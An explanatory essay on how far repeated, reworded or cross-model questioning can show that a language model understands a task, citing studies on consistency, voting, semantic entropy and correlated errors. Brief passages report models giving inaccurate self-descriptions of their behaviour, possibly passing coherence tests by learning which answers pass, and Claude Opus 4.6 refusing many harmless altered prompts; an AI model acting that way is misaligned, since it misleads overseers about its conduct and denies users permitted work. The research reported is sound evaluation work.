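An experiment on attitudes to risk shows that a large number of questions can still cover a narrow range. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four leading models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens, repeated each choice 50 times, reworded the prompt in 37 ways and added a true or irrelevant sentence in 31 other versions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their behaviour across these versions, and both chose almost as if they were calculating which option paid more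 on average.

Mikaelson and colleagues concluded that the models' near-perfect stability on the small bet was not enough to establish a general policy. When the researchers raised the average value of a bet from 10 dollars to 10 million, both models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol began neutral and ended up willing to give up about 8 percent of the average value for certainty, while Gemini went from about 5 percent to 15.

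### Rivals that also succeed

Varied questions help only if the rival hypothesis predicts more mistakes on them than understanding does. If a better shortcut gets 90 percent of new patients right, ten successes favour understanding by a factor of only (0.95/0.90)^10, or about 1.7, and the doctor would need about 85 independent successes to reach a factor of 99. If the rival also predicts success with probability 0.95, the ratio stays at 1 however many patients she tries.

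A rival explanation of this kind limits her confidence even as she rules out others. Suppose she assigns a probability of 20 percent to understanding, 60 percent to the crude shortcut, and 20 percent to some other method that succeeds as often as understanding would. Ten right answers almost rule out the crude shortcut, but they raise her confidence in understanding only to 49 percent, and further successes of the same kind could not raise it above 50 percent.

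She can do better by choosing questions for which the rival explanations predict different answers. If she suspects the model uses the rule "pregnant with high blood pressure, so preeclampsia", she can describe a pregnant woman with long-standing high blood pressure whose pain comes from gallstones. A model using that rule might have only a 10 percent chance of diagnosing this patient correctly. If a model that understands still has a 95 percent chance, each correct diagnosis multiplies the odds that the model understands by 9.5, and two such diagnoses raise the odds nearly as much as the ten ordinary ones.

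Some rival explanations for consistency are hard to test this way. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies to language models the tests that economists use to check whether people's stated preferences are coherent. The newest models passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. However, the paper notes that models trained on the economists' own literature may have learned which answers pass. They could then pass without having a coherent set of values.

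Accounts of understanding differ on whether a method that answers every question correctly could still be something other than understanding. On Hills's account, such a method may simply be understanding, while for Block, no number of further right answers could settle whether it is.

### What measurement theory adds

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, and worked out how much a test's reliability limits its validity.

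The standard theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores, and researchers often estimate it by giving the test twice and correlating the results. To check validity, they correlate the test with a *criterion*, some other measure of what the test is supposed to capture. Random error weakens that correlation:

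observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion).

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the highest correlation anyone could expect to observe between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Lin gives the example of a personality questionnaire with a test-retest reliability of 0.40. Even with a perfectly reliable criterion, the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63. With a criterion whose reliability was 0.62, it would fall to about 0.50. Lin also repeats the maxim that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, which is slightly stricter than the formula, since a reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of up to 0.63.

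Imperfect reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with what it is meant to measure. Raising reliability to 1 removes that limit, but the correlation can still be zero, because a systematic error repeats as consistently as the truth. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time.

Language models that grade other models' answers can also be consistent but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would have perfect test-retest reliability. Of the 16 models they tested for both reliability and position bias, two had reliability of at least 0.95 and a marked preference for one position. Qwen 3 8B, the worse of the two, favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders.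 Several stronger models showed almost no such bias, so high reliability didn't indicate whether a judge was biased.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested both properties on a larger scale. Earlier researchers had given language models human personality tests, and the results often failed to match the models' behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) even found that models whose questionnaire answers were less sexist tended to write more sexist reference letters. But those questionnaires were designed for people, so the mismatch might only have shown that human traits are the wrong ones to measure.

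Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding background nobody asked for. He gave each item to each of 25 models 30 times, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. Five traits emerged from the answers. To measure stability, he scored each model on its first 15 runs and again on its last 15, then correlated the two sets of scores.

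For comparison, he collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The next table shows how stable the self-descriptions were and how closely they correlated with the human ratings.

| Trait | Correlation between the two halves of the runs | Correlation with human ratings of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.994 | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.991 | 0.18 |
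| Boldness | 0.992 | 0.10 |
| Deference | 0.965 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusals) | 0.975 | −0.14 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this low figure, because even with that noise the correlation could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. The match was weak even for verbosity, since models that called themselves wordy did not reliably write more words.

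A model that reports its behaviour accurately would describe itself the same way every time. So would a model that has learned a stock description of a helpful assistant, which is close to the explanation Contreras suggests. Consistent self-descriptions are expected in both cases, so they can't show which kind of model gave them. For most traits, the behavioural ratings fit the stock-description explanation better.

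The study's stability figures compare averages over at least 150 answers per model, so they don't show how much single answers vary. Twenty-five models are too few to estimate the correlation for verbosity precisely, and it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The models may also behave differently when filling in a questionnaire than when chatting. And a model could describe itself badly but diagnose patients well, so the result doesn't predict how the doctor's model will perform.

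### Why inconsistency counts for more

If the model gives incompatible diagnoses for two descriptions of the same patient, the doctor knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. If the diagnoses match, that doesn't guarantee that either is right.

The ratios show a similar imbalance. If the success rate is 0.95 with understanding and 0.60 without it, a right answer multiplies the odds of understanding by 1.58, but a wrong one divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. It therefore takes between four and five right answers to offset one wrong one. If the model gets nine patients out of ten right, the combined ratio is about 8, compared with 99 if it gets all ten right.

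More generally, let p be the chance of a right answer if the model understands, and q the chance if the rival explanation is true. A right answer multiplies the odds in favor of understanding by p/q. This can never exceed 1/q, so a right answer is weak evidence when the rival explanation also makes one likely. A wrong answer multiplies the odds against understanding by (1 − q)/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

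Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, reports an extreme case from tests of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false beliefs. Its accuracy on one version fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result is little evidence about its successors. But for GPT-4, the zero score largely cancels the evidence that the 97.5 percent score seemed to give of a general grasp of other people's beliefs.

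The imbalance depends on which explanation is being compared with understanding. The understanding model and the stored answer each repeat "preeclampsia" with probability 0.99. A different answer on the twenty-first run therefore has probability 0.01 under both, so it doesn't favour memory over understanding, but it favours indecision over either of them by a factor of 50. Inconsistency is thus evidence against a *stable* grasp, but it doesn't show that the model memorised anything.

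### Whether random sampling explains the inconsistency

A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "preeclampsia" and 0.1 to "gallstones" will probably name gallstones at least once in twenty runs because of random sampling, even if it understands the case. The split may be sensible, because both conditions can cause this patient's pain. A competent doctor might hold the same view but would normally report only the more likely diagnosis.

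This objection is right about a single departure, so the doctor should count the departures. If eighteen of twenty answers are "preeclampsia", the result favours the 0.9 model over an evenly split one by about 1,600 to 1. If only ten are, it favours the evenly split model by about 27,000 to 1.

She can also distinguish the effects of sampling from sensitivity to wording. Suppose the model names preeclampsia in eighteen of twenty runs on a clinical note, but in six of twenty on the patient's own account of the same facts. Sampling alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Contreras relied on similar averaging. For the seven models whose token probabilities were available, scores from 30 runs almost exactly matched scores calculated from those probabilities.

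Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in a model's answers. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models acting as judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. But Lin notes that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Random sampling does not always produce much variation, either. At temperature 1, Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the sure payment that each model treated as equal to the 20-token bet. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 had standard deviations of at most 0.034 tokens. The standard deviation for Claude Opus 5 was 0.312 tokens, but its estimate also shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the sure payments together or separately. Sampling seems unlikely to explain a shift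 that large.

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the scoring. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues showing that models can look sensitive to wording partly because the scoring marks acceptable answers as wrong. An exact-match program would count "preeclampsia" and "pre-eclampsia with liver involvement" as different diagnoses, so the doctor should check what the answers mean before she counts a disagreement.

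## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Twenty matching answers are evidence only if the answers could have differed. Whether they could have depends partly on the software that runs the model, which the doctor usually can't inspect. Some variation often remains even at a temperature of 0, which should remove it all.

### Identical answers by engineering

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation that remains at temperature 0 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was only in wording.

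The variation comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A company that serves a model to many users processes their questions in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same question can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is more probable, and the text that follows may then differ too.

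The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach.

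An operator could also get identical answers by *caching*, or storing the first answer to a question and sending it again whenever someone repeats the question. The doctor's twenty answers would then all be copies from a single run of the model.

Neither method changes what the model has learned. If it had learned the wrong birthplace for Feynman, it would give that birthplace all 1,000 times with the rewritten software. The doctor also can no longer rule out a near tie between diagnoses by repeating the question. A model that assigns a probability of 0.51 to preeclampsia and 0.49 to gallstones will name preeclampsia on every run if the software always picks the more probable token and the arithmetic never varies. The experiments in the rest of this section therefore sample at temperatures above 0, where a model's answers can vary between runs.

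### The case for agreement

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed *self-consistency voting*, which samples several chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common answer. The method is based on the idea that different valid chains of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. If a model gets a sum right 40 percent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time, the right answer can still win the vote easily.

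When a question has only two possible answers, a majority vote is right only if more than half the samples are right. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 samples is right about 79 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to about 21 percent and 2 percent. Voting makes the model's more probable answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

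Agreement can also serve as a warning light. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, which it checks by asking whether each implies the other. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the entropy in its simplest form is

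H = −Σ p ln p.

If all twenty answers mean preeclampsia, H is 0. If eighteen mean preeclampsia and two mean gallstones, H is 0.33, and if the split is ten to ten, H is 0.69. A high value suggests that the answer is unreliable.

Researchers judge such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

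Suppose a model gives two right answers, with entropies of 0 and 0.33, and two wrong ones, with entropies of 0.69 and 0. The wrong answer at 0.69 has higher entropy than both right ones. The wrong answer at 0 has the same entropy as one right answer and lower entropy than the other. Counting the tie as half, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in 2.5 of the 4 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. That figure averages a perfect score on the wrong answer that varied and a worse-than-chance score of 0.25 on the one that didn't.

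Agreement does quite well by this measure on ordinary collections of questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked eight configurations of open models 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, eight times each. The entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model, which is far better than chance. It was also more reliable across models than the entropy of the tokens in the answer.

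Voting can also help a strong model. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. Its first answers were right 97.3 percent of the time and its majority answers 99.0 percent. The vote corrected 18 of its roughly 28 errors and introduced none, though the researchers considered a gain of under two points too small to matter in practice. On a separate official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got two wrong and gave the same wrong answer to each all five times, so voting could not correct them.

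### How often a model agrees with itself and is wrong

The results are much less encouraging when the questions are hard for the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each of the 53 members of a graduate computer science course asked each of their assigned questions 50 times at temperature 1.

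More agreement went with more correct answers in every condition, but the relation was weak. The correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match in ranking. They were higher in the mathematics competition than on GPQA for every model. This makes sense, because wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are four options than when there are a thousand possible numbers. The doctor's question is open-ended, but only a handful of diagnoses plausibly fit her patient, so her case may be closer to multiple choice.

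GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the most consistent, but its consistency was the least useful for identifying correct answers. On GPQA, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed in 77 percent of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those high-agreement cases and in 52 percent of all cases, so a user who trusted only the high-agreement answers would have done little better than one who trusted every answer. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when participants told it to reason step by step. It was wrong in 42 percent of all cases and in 28 percent of those with high agreement.

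Some of this agreement reflected the letters of the options more than their scientific content. Ding took 48 of the GPQA questions and shuffled the order of the options. A model that had settled on a particular answer should have kept choosing it under its new letter. But the content of the most common answer stayed the same on only 35 percent of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56 percent for GPT-4.1. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained. Asking each question fifty times with the options in their original order could not have revealed this.

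These figures have several weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions seem to have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, which would make a correct and consistent model look consistently wrong. When Ding reran part of the comparison with a fixed version and a single prompt, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, 89 percent against 82 percent on average, although the two were equally accurate. In a check on Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 also agreed with itself more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but 36 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent of Sonnet's. That check covered only 48 questions with ten samples each, so the true gap could easily be smaller or larger.

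Consistency seems a poor way to choose between models. In a preliminary experiment by Oesterheld, 32 models rated critiques on philosophical and similar topics. The better raters were somewhat more consistent when the wording changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.36, but GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, was among the most consistent.

A rule based on agreement can still save money. Ding simulated a system that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making more errors. The system could therefore use agreement to judge when further samples were pointless, which is easier than judging whether the answer was right.

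### Errors that survive every repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that models give repeatedly. They asked models science and trivia questions, taking one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they counted it as a *self-consistent error*. If the first answer was wrong and at least one of the others differed in meaning, they counted it as an inconsistent error.

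They did this with nine sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A larger model's consistent answers can be more trustworthy than a smaller model's, even when repetition exposes a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, makes 30 errors that vary when the question is repeated, and makes 10 that don't. A larger model answers 85 correctly, with 5 errors that vary and the same 10 that don't. If all the correct answers are stable, then 60 of the small model's 70 stable answers are correct (86 percent), compared with 85 of the larger model's 95 (89 percent). The larger model makes fewer errors, but repetition would expose only a third of them, compared with three quarters of the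 small model's.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

| Detector | What it uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings over repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | How probable the model made its own answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
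| Self-check | The probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | The same, plus the internal activity of another model reading the answer | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The researchers selected errors that did not vary, and entropy measures only variation, so these errors were bound to look at least as safe as most correct answers. The declines in the other rows are more informative because the definition did not require them. They suggest that self-consistent errors resemble the model's correct answers in more ways than being repeated.

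The definition also depends on the temperature, and some of these errors might have varied at a higher one. Tan and colleagues didn't establish what causes the errors, though they mention common misconceptions in the training text as a possible cause.

### When voting makes things worse

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, taking a majority vote over repeated samples should lower its accuracy on that question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing a majority vote with a single sample, using 64 samples on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

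Both results can be true because the losses are smaller than the gains. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model gives the right answer in 20 percent of its samples and the same wrong answer in 60 percent. A majority vote over many samples reduces its accuracy on both from 20 percent to almost nothing. On a third question, the right answer is the most common, at 40 percent, and the vote raises accuracy to nearly 100 percent. Voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions but raises the average from about 27 to 33 percent. With four options, voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most about 50 percentage points and raise it by up to about 75. Bahuguna's largest loss was 47 points and his largest gain was 70.

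Someone who only cares about the total score might still choose answers by vote. The doctor has one patient and wants to know whether the vote is misleading on her question, which the level of agreement didn't reliably show. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time, though that was better than at lower levels of agreement. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly lower than when its samples were widely split.

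Bahuguna also checked whether the model's probabilities could distinguish the better samples. When Qwen wrote the letter of its answer, it usually put almost all its probability on that letter, even in samples that contradicted the majority. In the typical sample of this kind, the odds against the next most likely letter were at least 780 million to one. Two runs can therefore reach opposite answers, both with apparently complete certainty. He infers that the reasoning had already determined the answer by then, and that answers vary because the model writes different lines of reasoning.

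Both models are small and old, and Llama scored barely above the 25 percent that guessing would give. Bahuguna wanted to repeat the test on models that reason at length, but those models used up their word limits or were unavailable on the paid services he could afford.

### Why wrong answers agree

Repeated samples can agree without influencing one another. A loaded die that favours six will show six again and again, even though each throw is independent.

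Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers independent draws can explain. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model picks each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a run they had held back. For five open models on GPQA and AIME, the simulated draws reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers.

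In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the loaded die accounted for 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The rest may reflect the course members' different prompts, since a simulation that let the preference shift from run to run more than accounted for the remaining agreement. The GPT-4.1 data and the open-model data came from different procedures, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the models alone.

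More repetitions therefore show only which answer the model favors, and twenty may be enough for that. Zhang and colleagues do not settle where the preference comes from, and they describe agreement as "graded evidence, not certification".

### What reasoning does to repeated errors

The models that people now use for difficult questions usually reason before answering. Their mistakes might vary more than those of other models, because they have more steps at which to go wrong. Comparing the two kinds of model can't settle this, because they also differ in size, training text and many other ways.

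Althoubi avoided that problem by using Qwen3 models, which let the user switch reasoning on and off without changing the network. He tested two sizes, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, which gave ten comparisons. The comparisons are part of a larger study with 74,944 samples.

His measure, the *collision index*, is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random from the answers to one question, give the same answer. If a model gives n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

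C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose five of the doctor's runs are wrong, and four say "gallstones" while one says "hepatitis". Then

C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6.

The index would be 1 if all five answers were gallstones and 0 if all five differed. It excludes right answers, so a model can't raise it just by being more accurate.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
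|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than with it off. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all ten results going in this direction would be 1 in 1,024, although the comparisons share models and questions and so aren't fully independent. On MATH-500, the larger model produced 334 distinct answers with reasoning on and 542 with it off.

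One objection is that reasoning changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the few errors that remain may come from trick questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. One comparison had too few such questions to use. The other nine all still showed more coincidence with reasoning on, and the typical increase fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124.

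But reasoning also makes errors much rarer. The Qwen3 models got fewer than half their samples right on an average of 37 percent of questions with reasoning off, and 14 percent with it on. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A doctor who turns reasoning on should expect fewer wrong diagnoses, but asking again will be less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

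Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. It can't be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. It is also unclear why separate chains of reasoning end at the same mistake. A preference for certain option letters doesn't seem to be the cause, because the network and the options were the same in both modes.

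### Asking a different model

If the doctor's model has a lasting bias towards one answer, a second model might not share that bias. Evidence on whether models share such biases looks contradictory at first.

Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, meaning it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Llama consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of them, which suggests that a second model would rarely repeat the first one's consistent errors.

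In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models and found that their wrong answers often matched. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

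The two studies measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started from the first model's errors and counted those where the second model gave the same wrong answer on every sample. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama was wrong on 20 percent of the questions Qwen got wrong, matched Qwen's answer in 60 percent of those cases and repeated it every time in 80 percent of the matches. The models would agree on 60 percent of the questions both got wrong, but the overlap by the second measure would be only 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6 percent. Two models also have more room to differ when they answer freely than when they choose from a list of options.

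For a doctor consulting two models, it matters how often both fail on the same patients and how often they then name the same wrong disease. Suppose each model diagnoses 80 percent of patients correctly, and when both are wrong, they give the same diagnosis 60 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would misdiagnose 4 percent of patients, and a diagnosis they agreed on would be right about 96 percent of the time. If they tended to fail on the same patients, and both misdiagnosed 12 percent, an agreed diagnosis would be right about 91 percent of the time. If the second model were a copy of the first, an agreed diagnosis would be right only 80 percent of the time, the same as one model's diagnosis alone.

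Real models fall somewhere along this range, but it is hard to tell where from the outside. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even across companies.

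Newer models also tend to share wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, compared with about 5 expected from how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study of financial questions, by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

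A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but identifying a correct model on each question would have required already knowing the answer.

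Shared errors also matter when a doctor asks a second model to check the first model's diagnosis instead of making its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same errors. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

A second model can still help somewhat in detecting these errors, as the last row of the table of detectors suggests. Adding a second model to process the answers raised the probe's AUROC on Llama's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When Tan and colleagues tried four second models on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, Llama-3.1-70B, which was both much larger and from another company, improved detection the most. These probes need access to the second model's internal activity and training on answers already marked right or wrong. A doctor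 with two chat windows has neither and can compare only what the two models write.

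## Experiments that change the question or the task

The doctor can also learn more from a single model by changing what she asks it. Some changes, such as listing the findings in a different order, should not affect the diagnosis, while others should make the model reconsider. She can also change the task by asking the model to define the disease, pick out the patients who have it, or check a diagnosis it made earlier.

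As with the ten different patients, changing the question or the task tests more than repetition does because rival explanations predict different results, although no single change gives evidence against every rival explanation.

| Change | What a good grasp should produce | What a pass counts against | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | The same answer | Dependence on particular phrases | A stored answer that the model can find under the new wording |
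| An irrelevant detail | The same answer | A habit of using every fact supplied | A stored answer, or a shortcut that uses other details |
| New numbers or findings | An answer that changes as the subject requires | A stored answer | A shortcut that also works in the new cases |
| A missing or impossible fact | An objection to the question | A habit of always computing something | A habit of objecting to odd questions |
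| A new task | The same concept, applied correctly | A memorised definition | A separate method for each task |

### New wording and new numbers

In 2024 Xenia Ohmer, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes proposed a test they called *multisense consistency*. The name comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. The researchers reasoned that a model that understands the world should give the same answer however a question is expressed. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in several languages and in paraphrase, and found that its answers varied with the form of the question.

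In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school arithmetic problems into templates for generating new versions, which makes the test harder to pass from memory. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that they also found that adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. Suppose a shop sells 12 pencils on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's pencils are shorter than usual. The shop has sold 27 pencils, but a model that has learned to use every number in a problem may subtract the four.

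Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests for four models. Six kinds of change did not change the correct answer: paraphrase, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences, padding and contradictory instructions. Each came in five strengths. A seventh kind made the problem unanswerable, so the model should have refused or objected. For each kind, Golsefid recorded a *collapse point*, the lowest strength at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the original problems. For a model that scores 95 percent on the original problems, the threshold is 76 percent.

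The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and new layouts well. The performance of all four dropped sharply when they were given contradictory instructions. They also did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, computing an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, but they reliably objected when a problem left out essential information.

The collapse under contradictory instructions is weak evidence about arithmetic. When a prompt tells a model with apparent authority to use the wrong operation, the model may understand the problem and still obey. The problems with impossible premises are more revealing. Anyone who pictures a shopkeeper selling 30 apples from a box of 20 will notice that something is wrong, while a procedure that only matches the form of the problem will subtract one number from the other. However, the four models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini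 and Phi-4-mini) date from 2024 and 2025, and two are small.

### How newer models cope

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, replacing words with their opposites, or interleaving two problems letter by letter. Every prompt included instructions for undoing the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score but is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The five open models fared much worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54 percent.

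This is good evidence that the two leading models don't depend on a problem looking familiar, but much weaker evidence that they aren't recalling solutions. All 13 changes are reversible, so a model that decodes the text correctly recovers a published competition problem, whose solution may have been in its training data. Changing the numbers would test for that, but as Golikov and colleagues point out, a model might then fail because the new arithmetic is harder, not because its reasoning is at fault.

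Resilience to one kind of change also does not guarantee resilience to another. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on text with typing errors. On clean text, the model was about equally accurate with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, keyboard typos lowered its average accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, the largest loss among the leading systems in the study. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the disruption worse. With samples of only 100, small differences between systems could be chance. But GPT-5.4 had handled reversed and scrambled problems well when the prompt explained the scrambling and the model ran at a very high reasoning setting, so robustness seems to depend on the conditions as well as the model.

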